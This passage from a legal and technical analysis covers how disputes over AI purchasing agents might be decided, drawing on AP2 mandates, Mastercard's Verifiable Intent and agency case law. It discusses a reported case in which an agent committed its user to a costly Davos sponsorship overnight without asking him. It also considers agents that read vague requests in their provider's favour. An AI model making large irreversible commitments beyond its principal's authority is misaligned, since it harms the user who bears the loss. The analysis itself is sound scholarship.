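AP2 allows two arrangements for signing the user's approval. In one, an outside issuer gives the user a credential and the surface signs with the user's key. In the other, the agent's provider runs the surface and signs with its own key, and everyone else trusts the provider to have obtained consent. The second arrangement is simpler and may well be good enough for a merchant. But if the user later brings a claim against the provider, the provider would be offering its own signature as proof that the user agreed.

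Mandates also help only with purchases that go through a participating merchant's checkout. Heyneman's agent committed him by text message, so a mandate with a limit of zero might have blocked a card payment but not the promise. Eberhardt and Habiba add that a valid mandate does not by itself show which version of an offer somebody accepted. AP2 solves this for a shop's cart by including the hash, but a deal that two parties reach over a night of messages has no equivalent.

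### How merchants and payment firms check the limits

In the sample data, the shoes cost $199, the limit is $200, and the open mandates expire after an hour. The merchant's software compares the product code and quantity with the approved ones and looks for the shop's name on the approved list. On the payment side, software checks that $199 is within the limit and that the payee is approved. Ordinary code has to make all these checks because AP2's designers assume outsiders will sometimes trick the language model. A limit that the checking software doesn't recognise counts as failed, although the merchant can then ask the user to come back and approve the cart personally.

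Ordinary code can only check limits that somebody has defined precisely. The built-in checkout limits cover only merchants and items. The payment limits cover the amount, payee, payment method, payment date, repeat purchases and total budget. Davis Wright Tremaine listed refundability among the terms that AP2 standardised in 2025, but the current built-in limits don't include it. The sample checkout mentions 30-day returns, so a reviewer could see what the merchant offered, but not whether the user cared about returns. Developers can add new types of limit if the merchants' software supports them.

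### What selective disclosure hides

AP2 uses selective disclosure: the agent shows each party only the parts of a mandate it needs. Suppose the user approved two colours of shoe and three shops. The signed mandate contains a hash in place of each colour and shop, with random data mixed in so that nobody can guess the text behind it. When the agent buys the red pair, it reveals "red" and the name of that shop. The shop doesn't learn the other colour or the names of the other two shops, and the trusted surface can add dummy hashes so that the shop can't count the alternatives. The payment firms receive the amount and the payee but not the list of goods.

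Keeping the two mandates separate protects privacy but divides the evidence between them. A card issuer with only the Payment Mandate can confirm that the price was within the limit, but not that the shoes were the right ones. The two mandates contain matching hashes, so a decider can link them, but must first get the Checkout Mandate from the merchant or the agent. AP2 does not yet specify how to request it or how long anyone must keep it.

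EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, has released for comment a draft framework that may help. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would give the parties to a card payment a way to find out what the consumer authorised.

AP2 lists the parties who may be able to supply the mandates in a dispute, and the user is not among them. A user would be wise to save a copy, including the parts that other parties didn't see. For instance, if the user had also approved a cheaper model, someone deciding the dispute from only the revealed parts would not know it.

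### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent on 5 March 2026. It developed the system with Google to work with AP2 and other protocols. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, describes a single record that links the cardholder's identity, their instructions and the agent's dealings with the merchant. (He is Mastercard's chief digital officer.)

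The record is a chain of signed layers. According to a summary by Legal Context Protocol, a separate project, the card issuer signs the first layer, which ties a person to a card and lasts about a year, and the user signs the second, which contains the instructions and limits. Pico (2026) describes the chain as running from issuer to user to agent. The first layer is a useful addition for whoever decides a dispute between the user and the agent's provider, because the card issuer usually has no stake in it. Like AP2, the system uses selective disclosure.

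Fourez asks how anyone can know that an agent is doing "exactly what we asked — and nothing more". The record can be used to check "nothing more" wherever the user set a limit, but "exactly what we asked" is harder to check. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how ready merchants' websites are for agents, calls mandates strong evidence for the facts signed in them, but notes that they do not show that the signed cart matched the person's request. Pico similarly complains that Verifiable Intent proves that the cardholder authorised the agent but not that anyone can trust the agent, though the post also promotes a product to fill that gap.

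The FIDO Alliance, the industry body known for passkeys, has now taken on both systems. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that Google handed over AP2 and that the new version supports purchases made in the user's absence. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported in April that the Alliance's payments working group, chaired by Mastercard and Visa, will review and develop both contributions. A second group, chaired by CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how users delegate to agents and how agents prove whom they act for. All of these companies build agents, sell goods or process payments, so the groups may find it easier to agree on whether a signature is valid than on whether the user understood what they were signing.

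The Alliance's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, sees the two systems as complementary. AP2 defines how users express consent and pass it on, while Mastercard's Verifiable Intent provides evidence of that consent for others to check. Both are still at an early stage, with AP2 at version 0.2 and Verifiable Intent labeled a 0.1 draft on its project page.

### A flight with a one-hour connection

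Goodwin gives an example of a purchase that could pass every check and still be useless. An agent books a flight that meets all of the user's specifications, but the connection leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could dispute the booking as unauthorised, arguing that anyone who asks for a ticket means one they can use.

To see what a mandate would add, suppose the user wants to fly from Lisbon to Denver on 4 May for no more than $900. The user approves the limits and leaves, and the agent buys an $840 ticket with a change of planes in Newark.

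| Question | What the mandates and receipts show |
|---|---|
| Was the price within the limit? | Yes, $840 against $900 |
| Had the user approved the seller? | Yes, if the seller is on the signed list |
| Did the user approve these limits? | Yes, as far as one can trust whoever ran the approval screen |
| What did the agent buy? | The full itinerary, if the seller's signed checkout includes flight times |
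| Could a passenger make the connection? | Nothing; airline and airport data would help |
| Did the user care about the length of connections? | Nothing, unless the user set a limit on it |
| Did the agent notice the problem? | Nothing; the action log might help |

The signed limits may omit even the route and the travel date. AP2's built-in date limit applies to the payment, not the journey, and its item limit matches product codes. To cover the route and date, the user would have had to approve particular flights by code, or the developers would have had to add a new type of limit. Otherwise the signed limits contain just a price and a list of sellers, and the rest of the request exists only in the conversation.

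Other records can answer some of the open questions. Airlines use minimum connection times for each airport, and if one hour is below the minimum for this kind of transfer at Newark, the provider will have trouble defending the ticket. If one hour meets the minimum and the airline sold both flights on one ticket, the provider can reply that the airline considered the connection possible. It is a separate question whether the request included an unstated condition that the ticket be usable, and a signature can't settle that.

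The user's case would be weaker if they had been present, because they would have seen and approved the final itinerary, including the one-hour stop. Still, an inexperienced traveller couldn't learn from a list of flight times that they would have to collect their bags and go through customs.

### Who wrote the mandate

The agent drafts the mandate, though the signed version can look like the principal's own words. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats how an agent works out the user's task as outside its scope, and none of the standard mandate fields holds the original request. Any mistake the agent makes in turning a loose request into fields happens before anyone signs, and every later check can still pass.

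One example task in AP2's documentation is buying two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. A mandate can easily record the price limit, but it can record "close to the main stage" only if the agent turns that phrase into a list of acceptable tickets, and the user may have a different idea of what is close.

The sample mandate for the trainers shows how a user could miss a mistake. The size appears only in the product code, which ends in "womens_9_0", and not in the title, "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". Suppose a man in Britain asks for the shoes in his wife's size, a 9, and the agent chooses an American 9, which is about two sizes too small. If the screen showed him only the title, his approval would be valid even though he had never seen the size.

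AP2 provides a partial safeguard. Before an agent makes a purchase in the user's absence, it must state how it has interpreted the user's request, and the user must confirm that interpretation. A man who confirmed "US women's size 9" in plain words has little basis for complaint. But AP2 describes the verified mandates only as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw, not of whether the user understood it.

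Contract law generally binds people to what they sign, even if they didn't read it, and a merchant can reasonably rely on that. In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related checkout standard, the stated purpose of the checkout mandate is to protect the business. The provider is in a weaker position because its own software wrote the text. Courts often read unclear wording against the party that drafted it, but that doesn't help here because the product code is clear, though wrong. If anyone kept the user's original message, a decider should compare the mandate with it before holding the mandate against the user.

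### How many limits to set

A minimum connection time of two hours would have prevented the flight dispute. Goodwin advises providers and merchants to record the type of transaction, the amounts, the permitted merchants, the timing, and how much discretion the agent has over anything the user did not specify. This last item is probably the most useful, since nobody can list every problem in advance. If the record included "ask me about any connection under two hours", the user would have a strong claim. If it included "use your judgement on connections", the provider would be in a much better position, but could still have to defend the agent's judgement.

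A card issuer's promise of protection may also depend on precise instructions. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) describes a framework in which the customer approves instructions and limits before the agent can obtain a payment credential. The framework had no live integrations when American Express published it in October 2026. The company's planned protection against agent error may not cover requests whose intent is subjective or impossible to verify, such as "best" or "really nice". A customer who asks for "really nice" seats could go without protection unless the agent translates the phrase into criteria that can be checked. If it does, the customer bears the risk that the agent chose the wrong criteria.

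More limits also mean more work for the user. Someone who has to fill in a dozen boxes to have an agent buy a plane ticket might as well buy it themselves. Similarly, Goodwin acknowledges that making users review a merchant's terms before every purchase would reduce the risk of disputes but make the product less attractive.

Some limits are also hard to check against what merchants publish. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe a resort whose page gave a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge but did not mention tax, so an agent could not tell whether a three-night stay fitted its budget. They also used automated rules to assess 330 merchants with online stores, and could determine the full price at only 18. This pilot measured what the sites showed to software that identified itself as automated. A signed checkout would fix the price at the last step, but a limit on refund terms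 is of little use if the merchant never states them.

Finally, a limit can be used against the person who set it. Suppose the user enters $2,000 for the Denver flight because the form won't accept a blank, and the agent buys a $1,900 ticket when good seats were available for $840. The provider can then cite the limit, which was meant to prevent overspending, as its best evidence. Setting a maximum price does not mean the user is happy to pay it, so a decider should read the limit together with everything else the user wrote, such as "cheapest". It would also help to know whether the user typed the figure, accepted a default or approved a number the agent suggested, but AP2 has no standard field for this.

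## Whether the agent's reading was reasonable

Even a principal's exact words, such as "cheapest" or "really nice", can have more than one meaning. If the agent chose a meaning the principal didn't intend, the decider has to judge whether that reading was reasonable, meaning that a sensible reader with the agent's information could have held it when the agent acted. Courts have long judged human agents this way, and some of the most useful cases are about badly written letters.

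### The test in section 2.02

The Restatement (Third) of Agency sets out the test in two sections. Under section 2.01, quoted in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, actual authority depends on what the agent, when acting, reasonably believes the principal wants. Section 2.02, quoted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), covers how far that authority extends and when the agent's interpretation is reasonable.

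If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning governs, however odd it is. An assistant who knows that her boss calls every New York airport "Newark" acts reasonably if she books him a flight to JFK. If the agent doesn't know, it must read the words as a reasonable person in its position would, considering the context, the facts the agent has notice of, and its fiduciary duty to act loyally for the principal.

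Whether the agent's reading was reasonable depends on the information available when it decided what to do, not on what emerged later. The principal can't fault the agent for missing a wish that no sensible reader could have detected. But the available information includes context, so the agent can't defend a reading that fits only the words.

Authority also covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Someone who sends a driver across the country with a package also authorises the driver to buy petrol. Asking a mechanic to fix the brakes may well cover ordering parts, but it doesn't cover opening a laboratory to develop better brakes.

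This part of the test matters for AI agents that click "I agree". In one of Open Casebook's examples, a collector hires an agent to buy first editions of gaming books. The agent may sign an ordinary purchase agreement, but not one in which the seller has slipped in a clause sending unrelated injury claims to arbitration. The example draws on a 2018 case in which the court held that a tax and estate lawyer had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form.

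The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case with the opposite outcome. Roofers opened packages of shingles with contract terms printed on the wrapping, and the court held the homeowners to those terms. Buying and opening shingles was part of the roofers' job, and the terms came with the shingles. By the same logic, an AI agent that buys a blender probably commits its user to the shop's returns policy, but not to whatever else the shop puts on the page.

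### Reading for what the principal wants

Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, describes an agent as an extension of the principal in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015). Some fiduciaries, such as trustees, use their own judgement about what is best for somebody else, but an agent carries out the principal's wishes, which the principal can change at any time. So when the agent decides how to act, it has to interpret an instruction as it reasonably understands the principal would wish at that moment.

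On this account, an agent shouldn't exploit the wording of an instruction. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest hotel near a conference, then forwards an email saying the conference has moved from Porto to Lisbon. An agent that books the Porto hotel has followed the wording of the request but ignored what the user now plainly wants. An agent that treats a spending limit as a target makes much the same mistake.

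The agent also shouldn't replace the principal's wishes with its own idea of what would be good for them. A sponsorship in Davos might have been excellent publicity for a small startup, but that would have been a reason to suggest it to Heyneman, not to buy it.

DeMott treats loyalty as essential to agency, but a provider might reply that it sells a service and owes its customers no duty of loyalty. She discusses a lawsuit against Priceline, whose customers bid for hotel rooms without choosing the hotel. They argued that the company was their agent and should have told them that it kept the difference when a room cost less than the bid. The claim failed because the customers had no control over how Priceline carried out the search. A user can normally stop or redirect an AI agent halfway through a task, so that relationship is closer to the legal definition of agency. If the duty applies,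 a provider that earns commission from partner hotels can't interpret a vague request in those hotels' favour.

### When the law excuses a mistaken reading

An agent doesn't break its contract by acting on an honest and reasonable reading of an instruction, even if the principal meant something else. The UK Supreme Court restated this rule in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), citing the House of Lords' 1872 decision in *Ireland v Livingston*.

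In *Smith v. Union Savings & Loan Ass'n* (1935), the Supreme Court of Colorado applied the same rule to a dispute over a loan. A Wyoming savings association agreed to lend May Ball $3,000 against a property in Colorado and relied on a local man, B. T. Smith, to clear the existing debts on the land. These included overdue taxes and two city assessments, for paving and a storm sewer, which the owner could pay in instalments. The association sent $551.60 and wrote that it "should pay in full the City improvement taxes" and an overdue tax bill. Smith cleared the overdue taxes but paid only the current instalment of each assessment. After Ball defaulted and the association lost money, it sued Smith and his company for $427.62.

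The trial judge directed the jury to find for the association. The Supreme Court reversed and ordered judgment for Smith, because the letters were ambiguous and his reading was reasonable. The money couldn't have covered everything the association said it wanted. The two assessments came to $436.70, and clearing the overdue taxes cost another $421.72. Paying instalments before they fell due was also unusual in Colorado. The court held that when an instruction can reasonably be read in two ways and the agent picks the one the principal didn't intend, the principal bears the loss.

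It also helped Smith that he had twice written to the association's people explaining which taxes he planned to pay, and nobody corrected him. An AI agent that states its interpretation before acting could give its provider similar protection, but only if the principal has a real chance to reply. If the agent messages a sleeping user at 3:00 and acts at 3:05, the message shouldn't count.

The court quoted an earlier Restatement, under which a principal's words create authority if, reasonably interpreted, they lead the agent to believe that the principal wants the act done. So if the agent misreads those words reasonably, the principal owes the third party whatever the agent agreed to and can't recover the money from the agent.

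The obvious justification for the rule is that the principal chose the words and could have chosen better ones. This seems fair to Smith, who was handling one loan for somebody else. It is less convincing for a provider, which can change how its product reads vague requests and spread the cost of mistakes over all its customers. A court might keep the rule but be slower to accept that a commercial product's reading was reasonable.

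### When the agent should have asked

The excuse has a limit, as the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (1970) shows. William Gardenhire and his former wife had sold their share of a property to buyers who paid in monthly instalments. He wrote to the title company handling the payments, telling it to pass his interest in each $200 instalment to her as child support. The following year the buyers paid off the whole balance of $9,749.31, and the company sent her that too. A year later Gardenhire learned that the children were in foster homes. He tried to cancel his instructions, but the money was gone.

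The letter supported either reading. Child support is normally a monthly payment, which suggests he didn't mean to hand over a lump sum. But the letter also allowed for all his money from the sale going to her. The court decided the company should have noticed the problem when the early payment arrived, and had a duty to call him. The court relied on the Restatement (Second), under which an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" ordinarily has no authority to act until it gets clearer instructions.

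Gardenhire's letter worked well for more than a year and became ambiguous only when something happened that he hadn't written about. AI agents will often face the same situation, since a short request can be clear until the agent runs into a price, deadline or condition the user never mentioned.

English law has a similar limit. In a 1983 banking case, Robert Goff, then an appeal judge, said that if an ambiguity is obvious from the document itself, the agent may well have to get it clarified before acting, if time permits, "especially with the facilities of modern communications available to him". This applies even more strongly to an AI agent, which can text its principal in a second. 39 Essex Chambers' *Philipp v Barclays Bank, the Quincecare duty and APP fraud* notes that a court applied Goff's statement again in 2001, and that a bank can be liable for failing to clarify instructions that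 are objectively ambiguous. On that wording, a bank can't defend itself by saying it didn't notice the ambiguity.

An agent cannot always tell that a request is ambiguous. If a user asks for tickets to see Hamilton on Saturday and means a local band, an agent that has never come across the band can reasonably buy seats for the musical. But if the user asks for a flight on "Friday 9 May 2026", the request contradicts itself, because that date is a Saturday. An agent with a calendar should ask whether the user meant Friday or the 9th.

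Judges can disagree about when a contradiction is plain enough that the agent should check with the principal. *Philipp* describes a case from the 1920s in which a customer sent his bank a telegram to stop a cheque. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal held that the mismatch should have prompted the bank to check with him. The House of Lords didn't question the duty but decided the bank hadn't broken it on the facts.

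An agent also has no general duty to question a clear instruction. Fraudsters deceived Mrs Philipp into asking Barclays to make a payment. The Supreme Court held that a bank's duty of care in interpreting instructions doesn't apply to a valid payment order that leaves no room for interpretation or choice. If Heyneman had typed "accept any sponsorship up to 25,000 francs", the agent would have had no duty under this rule to ask whether he could afford one.

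Clear instructions help the principal too. Where a contract prescribes exactly what a supplier must do, *Philipp* confirms that failing to do it is a breach, however careful the supplier was. A provider whose agent ignored a plain spending limit is therefore in breach even if the agent's reading came from good engineering. But *Philipp* concerned a bank, and banks have very little freedom in how they carry out a payment. An AI agent with a loosely described goal has much more, so the duty to ask will apply to it more often.

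### Comparing the risk with the cost of asking

Courts don't calculate when an agent should ask, but a simple formula helps to show what is at stake. It is an illustration and not a legal test. Let p be the chance that the agent's reading is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a sensible reader would have been 90% sure that Heyneman wanted the sponsorship. With p = 0.9 and L = $31,000, the expected loss from going ahead is 0.1 × $31,000 = $3,100, so the agent should ask unless asking would cost more than that.

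The formula also gives the confidence an agent needs before it can skip the question, which is 1 − c/L. If interrupting the principal costs $20 and a mistake costs $31,000, the agent needs to be more than 99.9% sure. If the interruption costs $5 and a mistake costs $100, 95% is enough. So the same vague wording could justify going ahead with a small purchase but not a large one.

The cost of asking includes more than the principal's irritation, because an offer may lapse while the agent waits for an answer. Let q be the chance that it lapses, V the value of the deal to the principal over and above its price, and k the nuisance of the question. Losing the deal matters only if the principal wanted it, so

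c = k + p × q × V

If V is $20,000 and there is a 10% chance of losing the offer overnight, waiting costs $1,800 plus the nuisance, which is below $3,100, so the agent should normally wait. With a 20% chance, waiting costs at least $3,600, and the agent should accept. But an agent can often reduce the cost of waiting by replying that the terms look good and that its principal will confirm in the morning, which may keep the offer open without committing anyone.

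Rasmusen (2004) uses economic analysis to examine the related problem of what should happen when an agent makes a mistaken contract with a third party. American lawyers will also recognise the similarity to Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, which compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size.

A decider should set p to the confidence a sensible reader would have had in the agent's reading, though nobody can measure that precisely. The decider shouldn't use the agent's own estimate, because a badly built agent could be very sure of a silly reading. Clarifying questions also become less useful as they multiply, since a user who gets forty a day will start approving them without reading.

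The formula and the case law can lead to different conclusions. In *Gardenhire* they lead to the same one, because the company risked thousands of dollars to avoid a phone call, and the buyers' money had already arrived. But the rule the Arizona Court of Appeals quoted depends on whether the agent should have seen the ambiguity, regardless of the sum involved. Taken literally, it would require an agent to ask what colour the user wanted for a $5 notebook. The word "ordinarily" in the rule probably leaves room for common sense.

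### The Davos case, argued both ways

Tasklet's maker could argue that the agent read the request sensibly. Heyneman asked for a result and went to bed, so he must have expected the agent to make decisions without him. Getting in front of an audience at an event like Davos can cost money, and leaving money out of a request doesn't rule out spending it. Heyneman later paid nearly €4,000 to attend, which suggests that he wasn't opposed to paying on principle, although the trouble had already started by then. An agent that stopped whenever money came up would also be of little use overnight, particularly with the event approaching.

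Heyneman could reply that a 24,000-franc sponsorship is different in kind from a speaking slot and too large to be incidental to one. The sum was more than six times what he ended up paying. If the agent could see that his company was very small, it had reason to think the purchase unlikely. Even if his original request was clear, the price raised a question he hadn't answered, as the early payment did in *Gardenhire*. The agent negotiated at length, so it probably had time to message him and make any acceptance conditional on his reply.

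The formula also supports Heyneman. The provider might argue that p was higher than 0.9, but p would have to be above 0.99 to bring the expected loss below $310. The provider might also argue that the offer was about to lapse. Nobody has published evidence of that, and losing the offer would have done Heyneman little harm, since he couldn't pay for the sponsorship.

Andrew Lee's explanation about conflicting instructions may hurt the provider. If Heyneman's prompt contained a visible conflict, the agent should have asked him about it. The explanation would help only if the agent had no way to notice the conflict.

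On the published facts, Heyneman has the better argument, and his strongest point is that the agent didn't ask him. The missing prompt could change this. If he wrote "do whatever it takes, I trust you", the provider could argue that he had already answered the question about money, though 24,000 francs would still be a lot to read into that sentence. If he set a budget of 2,000 francs, the agent broke a clear limit and the provider couldn't defend its reading as reasonable.

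### Whose reasonableness counts

So far the "sensible reader" has been a careful human. That is the natural reading of section 2.02, which refers to a reasonable person in the agent's position, and it matches what most users expect when a company sells them an assistant. But the words "in the agent's position" allow for differences between people and software. An AI agent that had all 30 pages of the terms in its input has less excuse than a human assistant for missing a no-refund clause on page 30. But it can know that the company was short of money only if it has seen that somewhere, whereas a human assistant might have heard it through office gossip.

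A provider may prefer a comparison with other AI agents, which has the advantage of being testable. An expert could give Heyneman's request to ten competing products, with the same simulated negotiation, and count how many sign the deal. If nine stop to ask, Tasklet's agent looks careless.

But if all ten sign, signing may still have been unreasonable, because the products could share the same flaw. A US appeals court faced a similar problem in *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats that went to sea without working radios. The court refused to accept that a precaution was unnecessary just because most of the industry did without it. The disputed agent also has to be compared with agents that were available when it acted, and these may be hard to find by the time of a hearing.

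A decider could instead judge whether the company that designed the agent acted carefully in releasing a product that could accept a five-figure deal at night without a spending cap or a confirmation step. The best evidence is the provider's own tests, earlier complaints and the cost of adding a safeguard. UK law provides a basis for this approach because, as *Philipp* notes, it implies a term of reasonable care and skill into contracts for services supplied in the course of a business.

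The choice of standard can decide a case. Suppose a carefully tested agent misreads one request in 10,000, in a way no sensible person would. If the agent is held to the standard of a careful human, it acted without authority and the provider may be held responsible, but if it is judged by its design, the provider did nothing wrong and the user bears the loss.

It seems best to judge the agent's reading by the standard of a careful human with the same information, and to use the designer's standard only for claims that the provider was negligent. Otherwise a provider could sell an assistant as a replacement for a person and then ask a court to expect less of it than of a person. Comparisons with other AI agents can be useful evidence in both kinds of claim.

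### Software without beliefs

Doubt about whether software can believe anything is an objection to using section 2.01 at all. If software can't believe anything, an AI agent could never have actual authority in the strict sense, even when it does exactly what its user wanted.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin accept for the sake of argument that AI programs have no intentions. They point out that the law can often judge conduct by an objective standard, without examining anyone's state of mind. Negligence works this way, and so does much of contract law, which gives words the meaning a reasonable listener would take from them. The people and companies that build and use an AI program remain responsible for it. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should be able to lower the standard of care they owe by using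 an AI program in place of a human.

The sensible-reader test works well for the main question in a departure claim because it doesn't depend on whether the software concluded anything. The duty to ask is also objective, because it depends on what the agent should have realised.

Agency law is harder to apply to an AI agent where it depends on a real state of mind. Under section 2.02, a meaning the agent actually knows takes priority over what the words would suggest to anyone else. For software, the nearest equivalent is the information in the model's input when it acted, which a good action log can show. Suppose the agent had access to a mailbox of 40,000 messages, including one that mentioned the company had $6,000 left. If the agent had opened that message during the task, it seems fair to treat the fact as known. If it hadn't, the decider should ask whether a careful assistant would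 have checked the company's finances before promising $31,000.

Honesty has no direct equivalent either. The rule in *Philipp* protects only an agent who acted honestly, and the Supreme Court of Colorado began by noting that nobody doubted Smith's good faith. An AI agent has no good or bad faith in the ordinary sense, but its provider has interests. If the agent regularly resolves vague requests in ways that earn the provider a commission, a decider could treat that like a human agent's self-interested reading and refuse to excuse it.

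Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which would likewise judge an agent by what it did, not what it believed. The name leaves open whether the agent should be compared to a careful human or a well-built product. Yao's checks on the log would make the standard more concrete, especially the check for irreversible or other high-risk steps that nobody confirmed, which the Davos agent probably fails.

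The flight with the nine-hour stop is harder to judge. Buying a non-refundable ticket is irreversible, but the user had asked the agent to book a flight, and most cheap tickets are non-refundable. If every irreversible step needs confirmation, an agent will have to ask before nearly every purchase. A workable version of the standard would have to depend on how unusual the purchase was and how much the user stood to lose. It might well allow the agent to buy a €90 ticket without asking, but not one that left the user in an airport overnight to save €40.

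## Evidence of intent that was never written down

The user who ended up with the nine-hour overnight stop had said nothing about stops. Perhaps they hate them and assumed everybody does, or perhaps they hadn't thought about stops until the itinerary arrived. Their complaint would sound the same in both cases, but different evidence could support it in each.

### Unstated intent and absent intent

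A principal's intent is unstated if they had a wish at the time of the request but did not mention it. Other evidence may reveal that wish, such as a message to a friend about never spending another night in an airport. If the principal never considered the point, the intent is absent, and the decider has to ask what the principal would have wanted if somebody had raised it.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000, and asks whether the instruction has implicit limits. It surely rules out selling stolen goods, even if the user never thought of that, because anyone can predict what the user would say. Whether it rules out borrowing another $50,000 is much harder to say. The user might not know either, and might answer differently on different days, so the decider has to choose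 a fair default rather than discover what the user intended.

A principal who had an unstated wish can remember it, but one who never considered the point can only predict how they would have answered, which is weaker evidence. If Heyneman didn't know that Davos sponsorships were for sale, he could truthfully say that he never wanted one, but that wouldn't show how he would have responded to an offer at 2,000 francs.

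Even a proven wish doesn't win the claim if the agent had no sign of it.

### Past dealings

Past dealings between principal and agent are often good evidence, because neither side produced them with a lawsuit in mind. They can change the effect of a direction that looks plain, as in the Washington Supreme Court's *Bevis v. Big Bend Abstract Co* (1911). M. L. Bevis had agreed to lend money on land owned by James Shelton. The Big Bend Abstract Company, which prepared summaries of land titles, regularly closed such loans for Bevis and his firm. Creditors then won judgments against Shelton, some of which became liens on the land, and Shelton sold the land to a Mr Kik. Kik provided $899.81 to pay the judgments. Bevis Brothers sent the money to the company in January 1909, with a letter saying that all the judgments and other liens had to be cleared so that the loan ranked first and Kik had good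 title.

The company gave $542.30 of this to Shelton and left the judgments unpaid. Kik had to pay them himself, and Bevis sued the company for the money. The court said the January letter alone would have left the company without an excuse. But the two sides had been writing to each other since March 1908, and that letter was the first hint that the company had to do anything beyond securing the loan. Less than two weeks later, Bevis Brothers told the company not to hold back the title summary until the judgments were cleared, adding, "We are not interested in these matters." The company had also never held enough money to both complete the loan and pay the judgments. The court found the company's reading justified and affirmed judgment in its favour.

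The decision is generous to the company, because an instruction to return a document before paying the debts is not an instruction to give the money to the debtor. Still, someone who had read only the January letter would have reached the opposite result. The same could happen with an AI agent if the user submits the careful first prompt as evidence but leaves out a later, impatient message.

Past dealings mislead when the earlier occasions were different or the principal never made a choice. Suppose an agent has added travel insurance to a user's last six bookings. If the user saw the charge each time and kept the policy, that is decent evidence that they wanted insurance on the seventh. If the insurance was a line in a receipt they never opened, the six bookings show only that the agent repeated its mistake. So how often the principal noticed something and could have stopped it matters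 more than how often it happened.

### Trade custom and the purpose of the task

Custom can explain why a principal left something unsaid. When Bevis complained, the company replied that it would have expected him to mention anything outside the regular course of business. The Colorado custom of paying city assessments by instalments helped Smith in the same way.

But Smith and the abstract company knew the customs of their trades. A consumer who uses an agent to hire a van or ship a painting may never have heard of the customs of those businesses, so it would be unfair to assume that the consumer silently adopted them. Customs also vary by place. An agent that adds a 20% tip to a restaurant bill follows normal practice in New York but not in Tokyo. Letting software negotiate overnight has hardly any established customs yet. A provider could show what its agents usually do, but that is the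 provider's own practice, which users may know nothing about.

The evident purpose of a task is easier to establish because it requires no evidence of what the principal privately thought. People buy plane tickets to travel, so the passenger with the one-hour connection has a plausible complaint. In *Bevis*, the court quoted an older US Supreme Court rule that an instruction should normally have the meaning a plain man would give it if he read it with reasonable attention and knew its purpose.

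It can be hard to decide how broadly to describe the principal's purpose. Heyneman's might have been to give a talk, to meet investors or to make his company better known. A sponsorship does little to help him give a talk but could work quite well as publicity for his company. Almost any act will serve a purpose that is described broadly enough, so a decider should generally prefer the narrowest purpose that makes sense of the request, unless there is evidence that the principal had something wider in mind.

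### The principal's other choices

A principal's other choices can show how they weigh one thing against another. If the user with the overnight stop had paid at least €60 extra for a direct flight on four of their last five trips, it would be hard to believe that they wanted to spend a night in an airport to save €40. Choices like these are more persuasive than later testimony because the user made them before the dispute and with their own money.

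Past purchases used as evidence of a user's intent should have been made with the user's own money. Someone who books direct flights on an employer's account may happily take the slow route when paying personally. The circumstances should also be similar, since a person travelling with small children makes different choices than when travelling alone. The provider may also present only the purchases that support its case, because it may hold years of data while the user has a few receipts. If it produces three occasions on which the user accepted a long stop, the decider should ask to see the rest of the purchase history.

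### Silence and later conduct

A principal's conduct after learning of an agent's act can show that they had allowed it all along, or that they accepted it afterwards. The High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906) deals with both. A New York manufacturer sold paper through agents in Sydney, whose written authority required them to make all deals in the manufacturer's name and submit all contracts to it for approval. In December 1903 the agents signed a contract to supply the Spicer firm, which needed the paper to fulfil a contract with a newspaper company. The manufacturer didn't perform, and when Spicer sued, the manufacturer relied on the approval clause.

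The trial judge threw the case out before it reached a verdict. The High Court agreed with the court below that there should be a new trial, so it never decided that the manufacturer had approved the contract. It decided that a jury could reach that conclusion, for several reasons:

- The clause was ambiguous. It could mean that the agents had no power to make contracts, or that their contracts stood unless the manufacturer objected.
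- The practice might have changed since 1901, when the parties drew up the authority. Spicer offered evidence that the manufacturer had fulfilled the agents' contracts with newspapers in Brisbane and Melbourne and taken the money, with no sign of separate approval.
- If the manufacturer knew about the Spicer contract and didn't object within a reasonable time, the jury could treat its silence as assent.

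The deliveries to Brisbane and Melbourne took place after the Spicer contract. Chief Justice Griffith thought they were admissible anyway, because later events can help prove what the manufacturer had permitted earlier. Justice Isaacs added an important limit. If words have one plain meaning, the parties' conduct can't give them another, but where words are ambiguous, the way the parties acted on them may matter a great deal. (*Bevis* is consistent with this, because the later letters there contained further instructions.)

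Silence doesn't always mean assent. Isaacs quoted an English judge who said that a stranger who writes that he will send goods unless he hears otherwise can't rely on silence, but someone already doing business with the recipient may reasonably expect an answer. Suppose Heyneman had read the overnight messages and said nothing for a week while the Swiss businessman printed his company's logo on the programme. By then the two would have been well into a deal, at least on paper, and Heyneman's silence would have counted against him.

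Nobody can assent by silence to something they don't know about. There was no direct evidence that the Sydney agents had sent the Spicer contract to New York, but Isaacs was willing to presume they had, because sending it was honest, in their interest and their duty. With an AI agent there is less need to presume, since mail server records can show when a notice arrived. But they can't show that the user read it, and a notice buried in a weekly summary is poor evidence that the user knew.

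### Ratification and the time to object

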